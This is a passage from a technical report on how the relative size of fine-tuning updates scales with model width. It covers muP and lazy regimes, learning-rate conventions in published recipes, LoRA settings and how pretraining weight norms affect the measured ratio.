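|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Grows as √n | Grows as n | Grows as √n |
| 1/√n | Level | Grows as √n | Level |
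| 1/n | Falls as 1/√n | Level | Falls as 1/√n |

Relative Frobenius change follows the feature change on unrelated inputs in every row, as it did in the earlier example with noise as input. A developer who kept relative Frobenius change constant across widths would be using the 1/√n rule, which would make aligned features change four times as much at width 16,384 as at width 1,024.

Everett and colleagues also analyse Adafactor, an optimizer that multiplies each step by the current size of the layer's weights. Its learning rate is therefore effectively the relative Frobenius change per step. For hidden layers in any of the parameterizations, the largest stable rate is expected to scale with width n as 1/√n under full alignment (an exponent of −0.5) and to stay constant without alignment (an exponent of 0). For the output layer under full alignment, the expected exponent is −0.5 in the standard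 parameterization but 0 in muP, because muP's starting output weights shrink with width as fast as the update does. Under full alignment, then, the relative change within a single family of muP models should fall with width in the hidden layers and stay constant in the output layer.

Real layers appear to lie between full alignment and none. Everett and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch and tracked how much larger a layer's outputs were than the sizes of its weights and inputs alone would predict. They express this as a power of the width, with an exponent of 0.5 for random weights and 1 for full alignment. In a model with 1.9 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, trained with Adam, the exponent for the feed-forward layers started at 0.5 and never exceeded 0.8. For the output layer, it peaked above 0.9 in muP and between 0.7 and 0.8 in the standard parameterization. Values were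 similar at three model sizes.

This exponent describes the whole weight matrix, so it does not give the alignment of the update alone. If an update changed features by ηn^p, with p between 0.5 and 1, the learning rate would have to scale as n^(−p) to keep that change constant across widths, and relative Frobenius change would scale as n^(0.5 − p). With p = 0.75, relative change would halve between widths 1,024 and 16,384, instead of falling by a factor of four as it would with p = 1.

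The experiments support the 1/n rule as a good practical choice. Across models of up to 26.8 billion parameters, the best results with Adam came from the standard parameterization, which outperformed muP when the learning rate was constant for the embeddings and scaled as 1/n for the hidden and output layers. In many other settings, however, the alignment assumptions of earlier theory would have excluded the best exponents.

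### Two networks that fit the same images

Yang and colleagues trained each image classifier from the previous section twice, once with muP scaling and once with neural tangent scaling. They used three-layer networks and full-batch gradient descent, which uses every image at every step and, unlike Adam, moves each weight in proportion to its gradient.

The middle matrix started with the same distribution of weights in both versions, but its learning rate was 0.1 in muP and 0.1/n in the neural tangent version. The output weights started √n times larger in the neural tangent version. This made the gradient at the middle matrix √n times larger, because the error signal passes backwards through the output weights. Together, the larger gradient and smaller learning rate made the neural tangent update 1/√n times the size of the muP update, or 1/64 at width 4,096.

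The measurements matched this calculation. Relative feature change and relative spectral change both fell as 1/√n under neural tangent scaling but stayed roughly constant across widths in muP. The output layer's alignment with its inputs began at about 1/√n in every network. During training, it rose to order 1 in muP but stayed at about 1/√n under neural tangent scaling.

Yet the training loss fell below 0.01 on average at every width. A network can fit its data with almost unchanged features because its output sums contributions from all n of them. In the neural tangent version at width 4,096, the output weights are about 1/64 in size. If every feature shifts by 1/64 in a useful direction, the output moves by 4,096 × 1/64 × 1/64 = 1. In muP, the output weights are about 1/4,096 in size, so the features must shift by about 1 to move the output as far.

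In the lazy regime, the features barely change during training. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights, so its output changes in proportion to the weight change. This approximation becomes more accurate as width grows.

If the starting weights have a stable rank proportional to n, the identity from the previous section shows how fast relative Frobenius change falls in each regime as n grows.

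| Regime | Stable rank of the update | Relative feature change | Relative Frobenius change | Fall in the Frobenius ratio from width 1,024 to 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| muP | Constant | Level | 1/√n | 4-fold |
| Lazy | Constant | 1/√n | 1/n | 16-fold |
| Lazy | Proportional to n | 1/√n | 1/√n | 4-fold |

The steepness of the fall would distinguish the two regimes if the update's stable rank were known to be constant. The theory for very wide networks implies that it is, but the fine-tuned models examined earlier did not fit that assumption well. A fourfold fall could therefore mean that features changed equally at both widths, or that they changed a quarter as much in the wider model. Relative spectral change would distinguish these cases because it stays level in muP and falls fourfold in both lazy rows.

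### A paper that gives muP a constant ratio

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe muP differently in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*. They study models that combine Transformer blocks with state-space blocks, which process text through a running internal state. They write that the Frobenius norm of an update, divided by that of the weights, is proportional to η√n in the standard parameterization but to η in muP, which makes it independent of width.

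The standard formula agrees with the calculation above for a constant learning rate. The muP formula holds only if hidden weights start with a standard deviation of 1/n, which would give the matrix a Frobenius norm of about 1 at every width. But Yang and colleagues and Everett and colleagues both specify a standard deviation of order 1/√n for muP, so the norm grows as √n. The relative change from an update of norm η is therefore η/√n.

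The discrepancy probably comes from notation. Seo and colleagues write the initial distributions as N(0, 1/√n) for the standard parameterization and N(0, 1/n) for muP. The standard entry makes sense only if its second number is a standard deviation, but other authors write muP's hidden-layer distribution as N(0, 1/n) with 1/n as the variance. If the paper's muP entry came from that convention, both entries describe the same starting weights. The claim about muP would be correct if it used the spectral norm instead of the Frobenius norm.

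The error does not undermine the paper's experiments, which measure how the best learning rate changes with width. Seo and colleagues assume the constant ratio but do not use it to find the best rate. Their muP runs used a learning rate of η/n in the hidden layers, and the best η was 1.0 at widths 256, 512 and 1,024 in all seven architectures, including a pure Transformer. In a finer search on two hybrid architectures, the best η stayed at about 1.5 from width 256 to width 2,048. If the best learning rate had followed the 1/√n rule, the best η would have risen to about 4.2 at width 2,048. These results support the 1/n rule, although the finer search used short runs of 2,000 steps.

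The same experiments show that a stable best learning rate does not guarantee that features stay the same size across widths. After ten training steps, Seo and colleagues compared the average size of each block's outputs at five widths from 128 to 2,048. In a pure Transformer with muP, the largest average was 1.5 times the smallest in the median block. In two hybrids, the ratios were 2.8 and 4.2. The expected exponent for muP is therefore a prediction about the features that researchers still need to check by measuring them.

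Earlier work on optimizers involved a similar confusion. Several methods scaled each update so that its Frobenius norm was a fixed fraction of the weights' Frobenius norm. Yang and colleagues trace one justification for this to a 2020 analysis by their coauthor Bernstein, which assumed that weights and updates have similarly distributed singular values. Because updates are much more concentrated in a few singular values, they recommend dividing the fixed fraction by the square root of the matrix's smaller dimension.

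### Moving a constant out of the weights

Absolute measures have another problem, because the size of a stored weight depends partly on the parameterization. At width 4,096, a hidden weight in the standard parameterization has a typical starting size of 1/64. The neural tangent parameterization produces the same output from the same input by storing a weight of typical size 1 and multiplying the layer's output by 1/64.

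The two networks can also stay identical during training. Adam moves each stored weight by about the learning rate, so the neural tangent version needs a rate 64 times higher to have the same effect on the output. With gradient descent, the rate must be 4,096 times higher, because the multiplier also shrinks the gradient. Everett and colleagues show that with these corrections, the two networks compute the same function at every step in exact arithmetic, even though each parameter changes 64 times more in the neural tangent version.

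The expected exponent for per-parameter change with width also depends on the multiplier. Under the 1/n rule, per-parameter change falls 16-fold from width 1,024 to 16,384 in the standard parameterization, but only fourfold in the equivalent neural tangent networks.

Dividing by the size of the pretrained weights removes this problem because the constant cancels, so relative Frobenius change and relative spectral change are the same in both versions. Wang's channel rescaling, described earlier, did alter relative Frobenius change because it used different factors for different channels. In practice, finite precision can break the equivalence. Everett and colleagues traced part of the difference between supposedly equivalent networks to epsilon, a small constant that Adam adds when it divides by the gradient's size and that can outweigh very small gradients. Once they corrected for this, equivalent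 parameterizations performed very similarly.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

These derivations start from random weights, but much of the reasoning also applies to a pretrained weight matrix that meets the conditions Yang and colleagues use to extend their argument beyond the first training step. The matrix's spectral norm and outputs must be the right size, and updates must not cancel the existing weights. Large pretrained models may not meet these conditions, since Fan and colleagues found that spectral norms grew with width under AdamW.

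Pretraining also aligns the weights with the inputs, which changes the expected exponent. Let A be the alignment exponent of the pretrained matrix, so that its output is n^A times the product of a typical weight and a typical input. Let p be the corresponding exponent for the fine-tuning update. Dividing the change in the output by the original output gives

**relative feature change = relative Frobenius change × n^(p − A).**

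If relative feature change is the same at every width, relative Frobenius change must scale as n^(A − p). For random weights and a fully aligned update, A is 0.5 and p is 1, so the exponent is −0.5. If pretraining has raised A to 0.7, which is within the range Everett and colleagues observed, the exponent is −0.3. Relative Frobenius change then falls by a factor of 2.3 from width 1,024 to width 16,384, instead of 4. If the fine-tuning update is only as well aligned with the inputs as the pretrained weights are, it doesn't change with width. Everett and colleagues took their measurements while training from scratch, so they did not measure p for a fine-tuning update.

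Fine-tuning could also be lazy, in which case a larger model's features would really change less. This is possible when output weights have size 1/√n, because a coordinated shift of 1/√n in every feature is then enough to move the output. Earlier theory assumed that training would produce such coordination, since the error signals that update the earlier layers pass through the output weights. Under that assumption, a very wide network in the standard parameterization must be lazy to keep its outputs from growing without limit. Everett and colleagues drop the assumption and find that every parameterization they study can learn features with a suitable learning rate. Whether a particular pretrained model is lazy during fine-tuning therefore depends on how its feature changes align with its output weights.

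The learning rate matters too. Everett and colleagues describe a trade-off in the standard parameterization when gradient descent uses a single rate for all layers. A rate of 1/n keeps the outputs stable, but the updates to hidden layers vanish as width grows. A rate of 1/√n updates the hidden layers properly but makes the output layer diverge. Seo and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Haas, Bordt and colleagues that makes this trade-off less severe for Transformers. In a "controlled-divergence" regime at large learning rates, networks with standard scaling still learn features, even at infinite width. Standard scaling alone is therefore not enough to make a wide model lazy. But fine-tuning often uses much lower rates than pretraining, so the result does not rule out lazy fine-tuning.

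A short run with a small learning rate can be lazy at any width. The error in a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the weight change, so a small enough update is always within the range where the approximation works. That range differs between models and can't be inferred from relative Frobenius change. Shiromani's DPO updates, for example, were tiny by that measure but had very high leverage.

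One way to test for the lazy regime is to add only half of the fine-tuning update to the pretrained weights. If the linear approximation holds, the model's raw output scores shift half as far as they do with the full update, on every input. A clear departure from one half rules out the lazy regime. A result close to one half is weaker evidence, because a network made only of matrix multiplications would give exactly one half if fine-tuning changed just one of its matrices, however far its features moved. A study therefore also has to measure the relative feature change, using the same text at each model size.

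## How much of the trend comes from the learning rates people choose?

Developers often fine-tune larger models with lower learning rates, and this alone can make the larger models' weights move less. Each Adam step moves every weight by about the learning rate η, so the distance between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained version depends on η and the number of steps.

### Three conventions for one step

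One Adam step changes an n-by-n matrix of random weights by η√n in relative Frobenius norm, as calculated above. A step on a single example has rank one, so its spectral norm equals its Frobenius norm, ηn. The weights' spectral norm is about 2, so the relative spectral change is ηn/2. The table starts from a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ at width 1,024 and applies three conventions for widening the model. The last is muP's 1/n rule, which keeps aligned features at a constant scale across widths.

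| Convention | Rate at width 16,384 | Relative Frobenius change, 1,024 → 16,384 | Trend | Relative spectral change, 1,024 → 16,384 | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10⁻⁵ | 0.032% → 0.128% | Grows as √n | 0.51% → 8.2% | Grows as n |
| 1/√n | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.032% → 0.032% | Constant | 0.51% → 2.0% | Grows as √n |
| 1/n | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.032% → 0.008% | Falls as 1/√n | 0.51% → 0.51% | Constant |

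The convention for choosing learning rates can by itself reverse the trend. Three groups using different conventions could fine-tune the same models on the same data and report that relative Frobenius change rises fourfold with width, stays level, or falls fourfold.

Actual Adam steps are somewhat smaller than η because the optimizer averages recent gradients, and those that disagree partly cancel. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports update magnitudes of about 0.2, steady over training and similar across layers. This figure must be in units of the learning rate, since the weights started with a standard deviation of only 0.02. If this factor is similar at every model size, it drops out of comparisons between sizes.

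### From one step to a whole run

If T steps at learning rate η all push a weight in the same direction, they move it by ηT. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and move it by about η√T. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026) fine-tuned two models on 50,000 examples in batches of 64, which took 782 steps at a peak rate of 10⁻⁵. If the rate had stayed at its peak, the two formulas would give changes of 0.0078 and 0.00028 per weight, a factor of 28 apart. Real runs fall in between, so two models trained with the same rate and number of steps can still change by different amounts if one has more consistent gradients.

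Most recipes also vary the rate during the run. The total distance depends on the sum of the rates if the steps are coherent, and on the square root of the sum of their squares if the steps are random. If the rate rises linearly from zero to a peak η and then falls linearly back to zero over a run of T steps, the sum is ηT/2 and the square root is η√(T/3), wherever the peak comes. A constant rate of η moves the weights twice as far for coherent steps and 1.7 times as far for random ones.

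The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of epochs (passes over the data), divided by the batch size. Doubling the batch size at the same learning rate halves the distance the weights move if all steps point the same way, and cuts it by a factor of 1.4 if their directions are random. A larger batch also averages out noise in the gradient, which can make successive steps more aligned and offset part of that reduction. A developer who gives the larger model a bigger batch or fewer epochs therefore shrinks its update, and a table of learning rates would not show this.

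### Published rates by model size

The Tülu recipes, from the Allen Institute for AI, list settings for models of very different sizes. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on Tülu 2, gives a supervised fine-tuning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁵ for the 70B model, and a DPO rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for all sizes. *Tulu 3* (2024) lowers both rates for its 70B model. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* uses the same rate, selected by validation loss, for both of its models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B.

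The last two columns of the table below show how much learning rate and width alone would change each step from the smaller to the larger model. They use the formulas η√n and ηn/2 and the models' published widths, which are 4,096 and 8,192 for the Tülu models and 3,072 and 4,096 for the final row.

| Recipe | Stage | Smaller model | Larger model | Ratio of rates | Relative Frobenius change | Relative spectral change |
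|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Camels in a Changing Climate* | Supervised | 7B: 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 70B: 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 1.0 |
| *Camels in a Changing Climate* | DPO | 7B: 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 70B: 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 | × 1.41 | × 2.0 |
| *Tulu 3* | Supervised | 8B: 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 70B: 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.4 | × 0.57 | × 0.8 |
| *Tulu 3* | DPO | 8B: 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 70B: 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 | × 0.57 | × 0.8 |
| *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* | Supervised | 3B: 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8B: 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 | × 1.15 | × 1.33 |

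Based on learning rates alone, the relative Frobenius change per step in Tülu 2 should be 29% smaller for the 70B model than for the 7B model in supervised fine-tuning, and 41% larger in DPO. If typical pretrained weights were equally large at both widths, as Fan and colleagues found for long runs with AdamW, the ratio of the two models' relative changes would equal the ratio of their learning rates.

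These effects are as large as some measured differences between model sizes. In the Llama 3.2 release, Wang found that the mean relative Frobenius change fell by a factor of 1.4 from 1B to 3B. A difference in learning rate smaller than the one in Tülu 3 could produce that whole fall.

In Tülu 3's DPO stage, the 8B and 70B models take different numbers of steps. The final preference sets hold 271,409 examples for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model. With one epoch and the listed batch size of 128, that makes about 2,120 and 2,610 steps. Counting this difference, the coherent distance per weight in the 70B model is 0.49 times the 8B model's, rather than 0.4. The listed batch size may be wrong for the 70B model, because the text of *Tulu 3* mentions increasing it. With a batch size of 256 for that model, the ratio would be 0.25.

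Some of these choices follow custom. *Tulu 3* chose its supervised fine-tuning rates after a hyperparameter search, but for DPO on the 70B model it lowered the rate because this is "common" with larger models, and then ran a small check. On the final data mixture, the average score was 74.35 with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 71.14 with 5 × 10⁻⁷. On an earlier mixture, the higher rate gave the better average, 72.74 against 71.17. The 70B model's average also varied between 70.0 and 72.6 when the random seed in the supervised stage changed, so gaps of this size are weak evidence about the best rate.

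### Adafactor fixes the ratio in advance

Adafactor scales each step by the current size of the layer's weights, so its learning rate ε is the relative Frobenius change per step at any width.

With ε = 0.001 and random weights, each entry moves by about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ at width 1,024 and 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ at width 16,384. The relative Frobenius change is 0.1% at both widths, but the relative spectral change of an aligned step is ε√n/2, which rises from 1.6% to 6.4%. Someone who fine-tuned a whole model family with one Adafactor rate would find equal relative Frobenius changes per step and might conclude that size makes no difference. But Adafactor makes those changes equal by construction, and the widest model's aligned features would have changed most.

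This applies only when Adafactor's parameter scaling is on. Everett and colleagues point out that Adafactor behaves like Adam without it. Scaling also makes steps compound, because a matrix with larger weights receives a larger next step. A thousand steps in the same direction at ε = 0.001 would multiply the weights by 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7.

### LoRA: three more settings that change the update

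Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B. For an n-by-n layer, A is r-by-n and B is n-by-r, where r is the rank. The update is ΔW = (α/r)BA, where α is a fixed multiplier. The update's stable rank is at most r, whatever the width n.

One of LoRA's two thin matrices, A and B, must start at zero so that fine-tuning begins from the pretrained model, and the other starts with random values. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) showed in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* that the usual choice, a random A and a zero B, allows larger learning rates than the reverse.

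The first Adam step shows why. If A starts random, it compresses the n inputs into r numbers, and the step gives B entries of size η. Each output then sums only r aligned terms, so after the multiplier α/r the feature changes by about αη at any width. If B starts random, the first step changes A, and each row of A sums n aligned terms. The feature then changes by about αηn/r, so the learning rate has to fall as 1/n to keep the change constant as width grows.

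The results in the table leave out constant factors. They follow Hayou and colleagues' analysis, in which either A's entries start at size 1/√n or B's start at size 1/√r.

| Method | Relative Frobenius change after one step | Feature change on the same input |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | η√n | ηn |
| LoRA, A random and B zero | αη/√r | αη |
| LoRA, B random and A zero | αη√n/r | αηn/r |

When A is random, α = 32 and η = 0.001, the feature changes by about 3% at any rank, but the relative Frobenius change falls from 0.8% at rank 16 to 0.2% at rank 256. At low rank, most of the update acts on directions absent from the input, and these contributions average out as the rank increases. If a developer instead raises α in proportion to the rank r, the relative Frobenius change grows as √r. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether higher rank means less change,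 depending on how they set α.

In LoRA, the effect of a learning rate depends on the scaling factor α. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* shows that halving α and doubling B's learning rate leaves training the same, apart from the effect of a small constant in Adam. B's entries become twice as large, but the weight update (α/r)BA is unchanged. A study of weight change therefore has to measure this product rather than A and B separately.

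If α equals r and B starts with random values, LoRA's first step matches full fine-tuning in both columns of the table. Consistent with this, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) found in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* that LoRA with this initialization had the same best learning rate as full fine-tuning when they trained only the last block of Llama-3.2-1B. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) also identifies a setup in which the best learning rate carries over from LoRA to full fine-tuning. It finds that the best rate for LoRA barely depends on rank in some setups and falls as 1/r in others.

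### What recent sweeps find across sizes

Thinking Machines Lab searched for the best learning rate for 14 Llama and Qwen models on the Tülu 3 data, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, then fitted it as a power of model width. LoRA's best rate was 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning. The exponent was the same for both methods but differed between Llama and Qwen.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), of the model-hosting company Baseten, ran a similar sweep on four customer datasets. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, they report that the best LoRA rate stayed at about 10⁻³ from 0.6B to 32B parameters in both Qwen3 and Llama, with an exponent statistically indistinguishable from zero in each family. This is in tension with Thinking Machines Lab's fit, where the two families' exponents differ, so at least one is not zero.

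The loss may vary too little with the learning rate to settle this question. Using a rate of 10⁻³ everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each case separately (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). When a dataset was left out of the fit, the predicted best rate for it was also off by a factor of about three in the worst tenth of cases. The choice of data can therefore change the best rate as much as published recipes change the learning rate between 8B and 70B models.

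With A random and B zero, the relative Frobenius change after the first LoRA step is αη/√r, which doesn't depend on width. If the LoRA learning rate were the same at every model size, the first updates would therefore be equally large relative to the weights, while full fine-tuning at a rate falling as 1/n would give a ratio that shrinks with width.

However, the first step alone doesn't reliably predict the best learning rate for the whole run. Analyzing only that step suggests that the best LoRA rate should exceed the full fine-tuning rate by a factor proportional to n/α. Thinking Machines Lab derives a factor of n/(2α), which with α = 32 is 16 at width 1,024 and 128 at width 8,192, but measured about 10 for every model. As B grows away from zero, changes to A also begin to affect the output, so the effective learning rate rises during the run.

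LoRA variants also work best at different learning rates. *Learning Rate Matters* tuned the original LoRA and nine variants and found that their peak performance differed by only 1–2%. Comparing the size of their updates at a shared rate would partly measure how well that rate suits each variant.

### Does the best rate fall because larger models need less change?

Larger models may be given lower learning rates because they need to change less. If a larger model already does most of what the new task requires, a few small adjustments would be enough and large steps would damage what it has learned, so a careful search would select a lower rate. The lower rates for 70B models in Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 would then be evidence that larger models change less, and correcting for them would remove the effect under study.

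Pretraining results count against this reading, because the best learning rate also falls with size when models start from random weights and have no abilities to reuse. Zhou and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward weights, with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For a fixed amount of data, the best rate was proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.22. Their models kept the same ratio of width to depth, so the parameter count grows roughly as the cube of width, and the exponent in width is about −0.67. Doubling the width would therefore multiply the best rate by 0.63, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for the supervised stages of the Tülu recipes. Fine-tuning might reduce the best rate further, but two recipes with coarse rates aren't enough to show that it does.

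Chen and colleagues held the pretrained model fixed and varied only how many of its blocks they trained. With updates stored in 32-bit precision, the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of trained blocks. The pattern held for supervised fine-tuning and DPO on models of 1B to 7B parameters. In reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted exponent was −0.80.

Their explanation is that each block reduces the loss by a similar amount per unit of learning rate. Training k blocks at rate η then reduces the loss in proportion to kη, so η must fall as 1/k to keep the reduction constant. In a 32-block model, each weight moves about 1/32 as far per step when all the blocks train as when one trains alone. The model and its pretrained abilities are the same in both cases, so each matrix changes less because more matrices are being trained.

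Larger models usually have more blocks. Llama 3.1 has 32 at 8B and 80 at 70B, so the 1/k rule would multiply the best learning rate by 0.4, which is exactly the ratio of the 70B rate to the 8B rate in *Tulu 3*. The match may be chance, since Chen and colleagues compared parts of one model, not models of different depths. The 1/n rule for width would multiply the rate by 0.5, and the two rules together by 0.2. Known scaling effects could therefore explain the lower rate for the 70B model even if it doesn't need less change.

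Numerical precision complicates comparisons of published rates. When Chen and colleagues applied updates directly to weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that discards very small changes, the best rate fell as 1/√k instead. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, their method gave full-model rates of 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ in BF16 and 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit precision. Both fine-tuned models solved 64.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, despite the eightfold difference in rate.

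A small update can also leave a model undertrained. In *NormTune*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on worked solutions to hard reasoning problems. LoRA at rank 256 changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did, especially in the earlier layers, and scored worse. When they raised the learning rate in the layers that had changed least, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose by a reported 13.44% and slightly exceeded that of full fine-tuning.

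Researchers could separate the two explanations by sweeping the learning rate at each model size and recording both the loss and how far the features moved. They would fine-tune several sizes of one family on the same data, with the same number of steps, schedule and precision. At each size they would try at least seven rates, each twice the last, with a few random seeds. They would plot validation loss against relative feature change on the same text, instead of against the learning rate.

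If the best learning rate falls with model size only because each step has a greater effect in a larger model, the lowest loss will come at about the same relative feature change at every size. It will come at a smaller relative change in larger models if they need less change. The location of the lowest loss could mislead on its own, because a model that becomes unstable easily may also have a low best learning rate. The smallest feature change that gives good results is a better measure of how much change a model needs.

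Suppose the small model's loss stays within 0.01 nats of its best when its features change by 10% to 30%. If the large model's range were 5% to 30%, it could learn the task with half as much change. If its range were 10% to 15%, its best learning rate would also be lower, but only because it tolerates less change. It would still need a change of at least 10%, as the small model does.

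## How do the pretrained weights' own size and the mix of layers affect the ratio?

For the same update, a model with larger pretrained weights shows a smaller relative Frobenius change. The size of those weights depends on the learning rate, schedule and weight decay used in pretraining. A whole-model figure also depends on how it combines different kinds of matrices, and their mix changes with model size.

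### How pretraining determines the norm

Weight decay is the name for AdamW's shrinking of the weights. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, each step multiplies a matrix by 1 − ηλ and adds an update whose typical entry is cη, where c is a constant below 1. If the update is perpendicular to the existing weights, the squares add, and the typical weight r changes as

r² → (1 − ηλ)² r² + c²η².

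Growth and shrinkage balance when 2ηλr² is about c²η², which gives r ≈ c√(η/(2λ)). Quadrupling the pretraining learning rate therefore doubles the size of the final weights, and quadrupling the decay coefficient halves it. Fan and colleagues give the same dependence on √(η/λ) and note that the balance point doesn't depend on the initial weights.

Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, measured how far the weights can shrink during one training run of a mixture-of-experts model with 932 million parameters. The run used Muon and a constant λ of 0.1, while the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. The root-mean-square weight fell by about 60% from its peak after warmup, to 0.029. The balance formula predicts a similar fall of 68%, since r should shrink by a factor of √10. The weights stayed larger than the formula predicts throughout the run because Muon's updates also pointed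 slightly outward, along the existing weights.

In a second run, Apte multiplied the decay coefficient by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak and kept all other settings the same. The root-mean-square weight stayed almost level and ended at about 0.16. The two runs had similar best validation losses, 2.675 and 2.630, but their weights differed in size by a factor of about 5.4. A fine-tuning update with a typical entry of 0.00029 would be a relative change of 1% in the first model and 0.18% in the second. Apte leaves the effect on actual fine-tuning to future work. He notes that Thinking Machines Lab pretrained its Inkling model with a similar decay rule, so released models already differ in this respect.

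The settings often change with model size too. Apte used a peak learning rate of 0.01 at width 256 and 0.0048 at width 1,024, partly because the larger model trained for longer. With the same λ, the balance formula gives a typical weight about 30% smaller in the larger model, so the same per-parameter change would be a larger relative change. Fan and colleagues recommend increasing λ as √n while η falls as 1/n. Quadrupling the width then divides the typical weight by 2.8, compared with 2 if λ stays constant.

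Norms also develop differently across the matrices of one model. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tracked them while training a 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. The query and key matrices stopped growing after 120 to 180 billion tokens, when weight decay began to dominate. The value matrices kept growing, and those in later layers grew faster and became larger. The input embedding, which had no weight decay, levelled off at about 250 billion tokens, whereas the output matrix peaked near 100 billion and then shrank. Stopping the run earlier would have changed the ratio's denominator by a different amount for each kind of matrix.

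A matrix takes roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps to approach its balance point. For OPEN-1B, that is about 11,000 steps at the peak learning rate and 111,000 at the final one. The whole run lasts only 81,000 steps, so the final norms still reflect learning rates from much earlier in training.

Some newer optimizers remove this dependence. MuonH rescales each hidden matrix to its initial Frobenius norm after every step. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) proves that weight decay then has no effect to first order, because the rescaling undoes any shrinkage.

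### The same update on larger weights

Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a typical weight of 0.02 and fine-tuning moves a typical entry by 0.0002. The matrix's Frobenius norm is 82 and the update's is 0.82, so the relative change is 1%. If pretraining had left the typical weight at 0.04, Adam would make an update of about the same size, but the relative change would be about 0.5%.

Larger weights don't necessarily make a pretrained model behave differently. In most current language models, each block normalizes the running vector before using it. If the embeddings and every matrix that writes to that vector were twice as large, the vector would double and normalization would remove the factor of two. Fine-tuning at the same learning rate would then change the normalized features about half as much, at least for small updates to those matrices. The smaller ratio would reflect a real difference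 in behaviour, but the scale of the weights would cause that difference, and doubling the learning rate for those matrices would remove it.

Marin's developers ran into this problem with an 8B version of their open language model. It followed instructions badly after a fine-tuning recipe that had worked for OLMo and Llama 3, and its weight norms were much larger than theirs. A much higher fine-tuning learning rate solved much of the problem, although the developers also fixed errors in the chat format.

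Marin's *Experiment 950* then tested the explanation on three 1.4-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on a trillion tokens. One used a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, which holds the learning rate at its peak for much of the run. The other two used cosine schedules, which lower the rate gradually. The final weight norm closely followed the area under the learning-rate curve, and the WSD model had the largest weights. All three reached similar pretraining losses.

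| Pretraining schedule | Peak rate | Mean AlpacaEval score after fine-tuning | Standard deviation over four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSD | 10⁻³ | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Cosine | 10⁻³ | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Cosine | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.10 | 0.21 |

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of instruction following, and all of these scores are very low. The gap between the first and last rows is more than twice the spread between runs, but the gap between the two cosine models is no larger than the spread. The WSD model also had a slightly higher training loss during fine-tuning, as expected if it had not adapted enough. Marin concludes that models with larger weights need larger updates to change their behaviour. But the schedules could have affected more than the norm, and each schedule had only one pretraining run. A cleaner test would take one pretrained model, double the embeddings and the matrices that write to the running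 vector, and fine-tune both versions with the same recipe.

### Moving scale between neighbouring parts

Scale can also move between two parts of a network without changing its output, as in Wang's channel rescaling. A normalization layer's learned gains, one for each channel, can absorb scale from the matrices that follow. Halving the query, key and value matrices offsets a doubling of the gains before attention, and halving the gate and up matrices does the same before a feed-forward block.

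The value and output matrices of an attention head are another example. In the Transformer equations in *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a head multiplies its input by the value matrix, averages the results over earlier positions and multiplies the average by the output matrix. The head's output is linear in each matrix, so multiplying the value matrix by 4 and dividing the output matrix by 4 leaves that output unchanged. If several heads share a value matrix, the output weights of all of them must be divided by 4.

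A network with one value weight and one output weight shows what Adam does after such a rescaling. Its output is proportional to the product of the two weights. Both versions below start with a product of 1, and Adam then raises each weight by 0.01.

| Version | Weights before | Product after the step | Change in output | Relative change, both weights together | Mean of the two relative changes |
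|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 and 1 | 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.020 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Rescaled | 4 and 0.25 | 4.01 × 0.26 = 1.043 | 4.3% | 0.35% | 2.1% |

The rescaled network's output changes about twice as much, but its combined relative change is about a third as large. For it to stay identical to the balanced version, the step would have to be four times larger on the value weight and four times smaller on the output weight, but Adam takes equal steps. Plain gradient descent would be further off because the gradient at the value weight is proportional to the output weight, so the rescaling makes that step four times smaller instead of four times larger.

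Pretraining can shift scale in this way on its own. For example, OPEN-1B was trained with weight decay on its linear layers but not on its normalization gains, so the gains can grow to compensate as the matrices shrink. A researcher can remove this ambiguity from the measurement by multiplying each gain into the matrices that follow it and comparing the product of each head's value and output matrices before and after fine-tuning. The rescaling still affects training, since Adam would have moved the two versions by different amounts.

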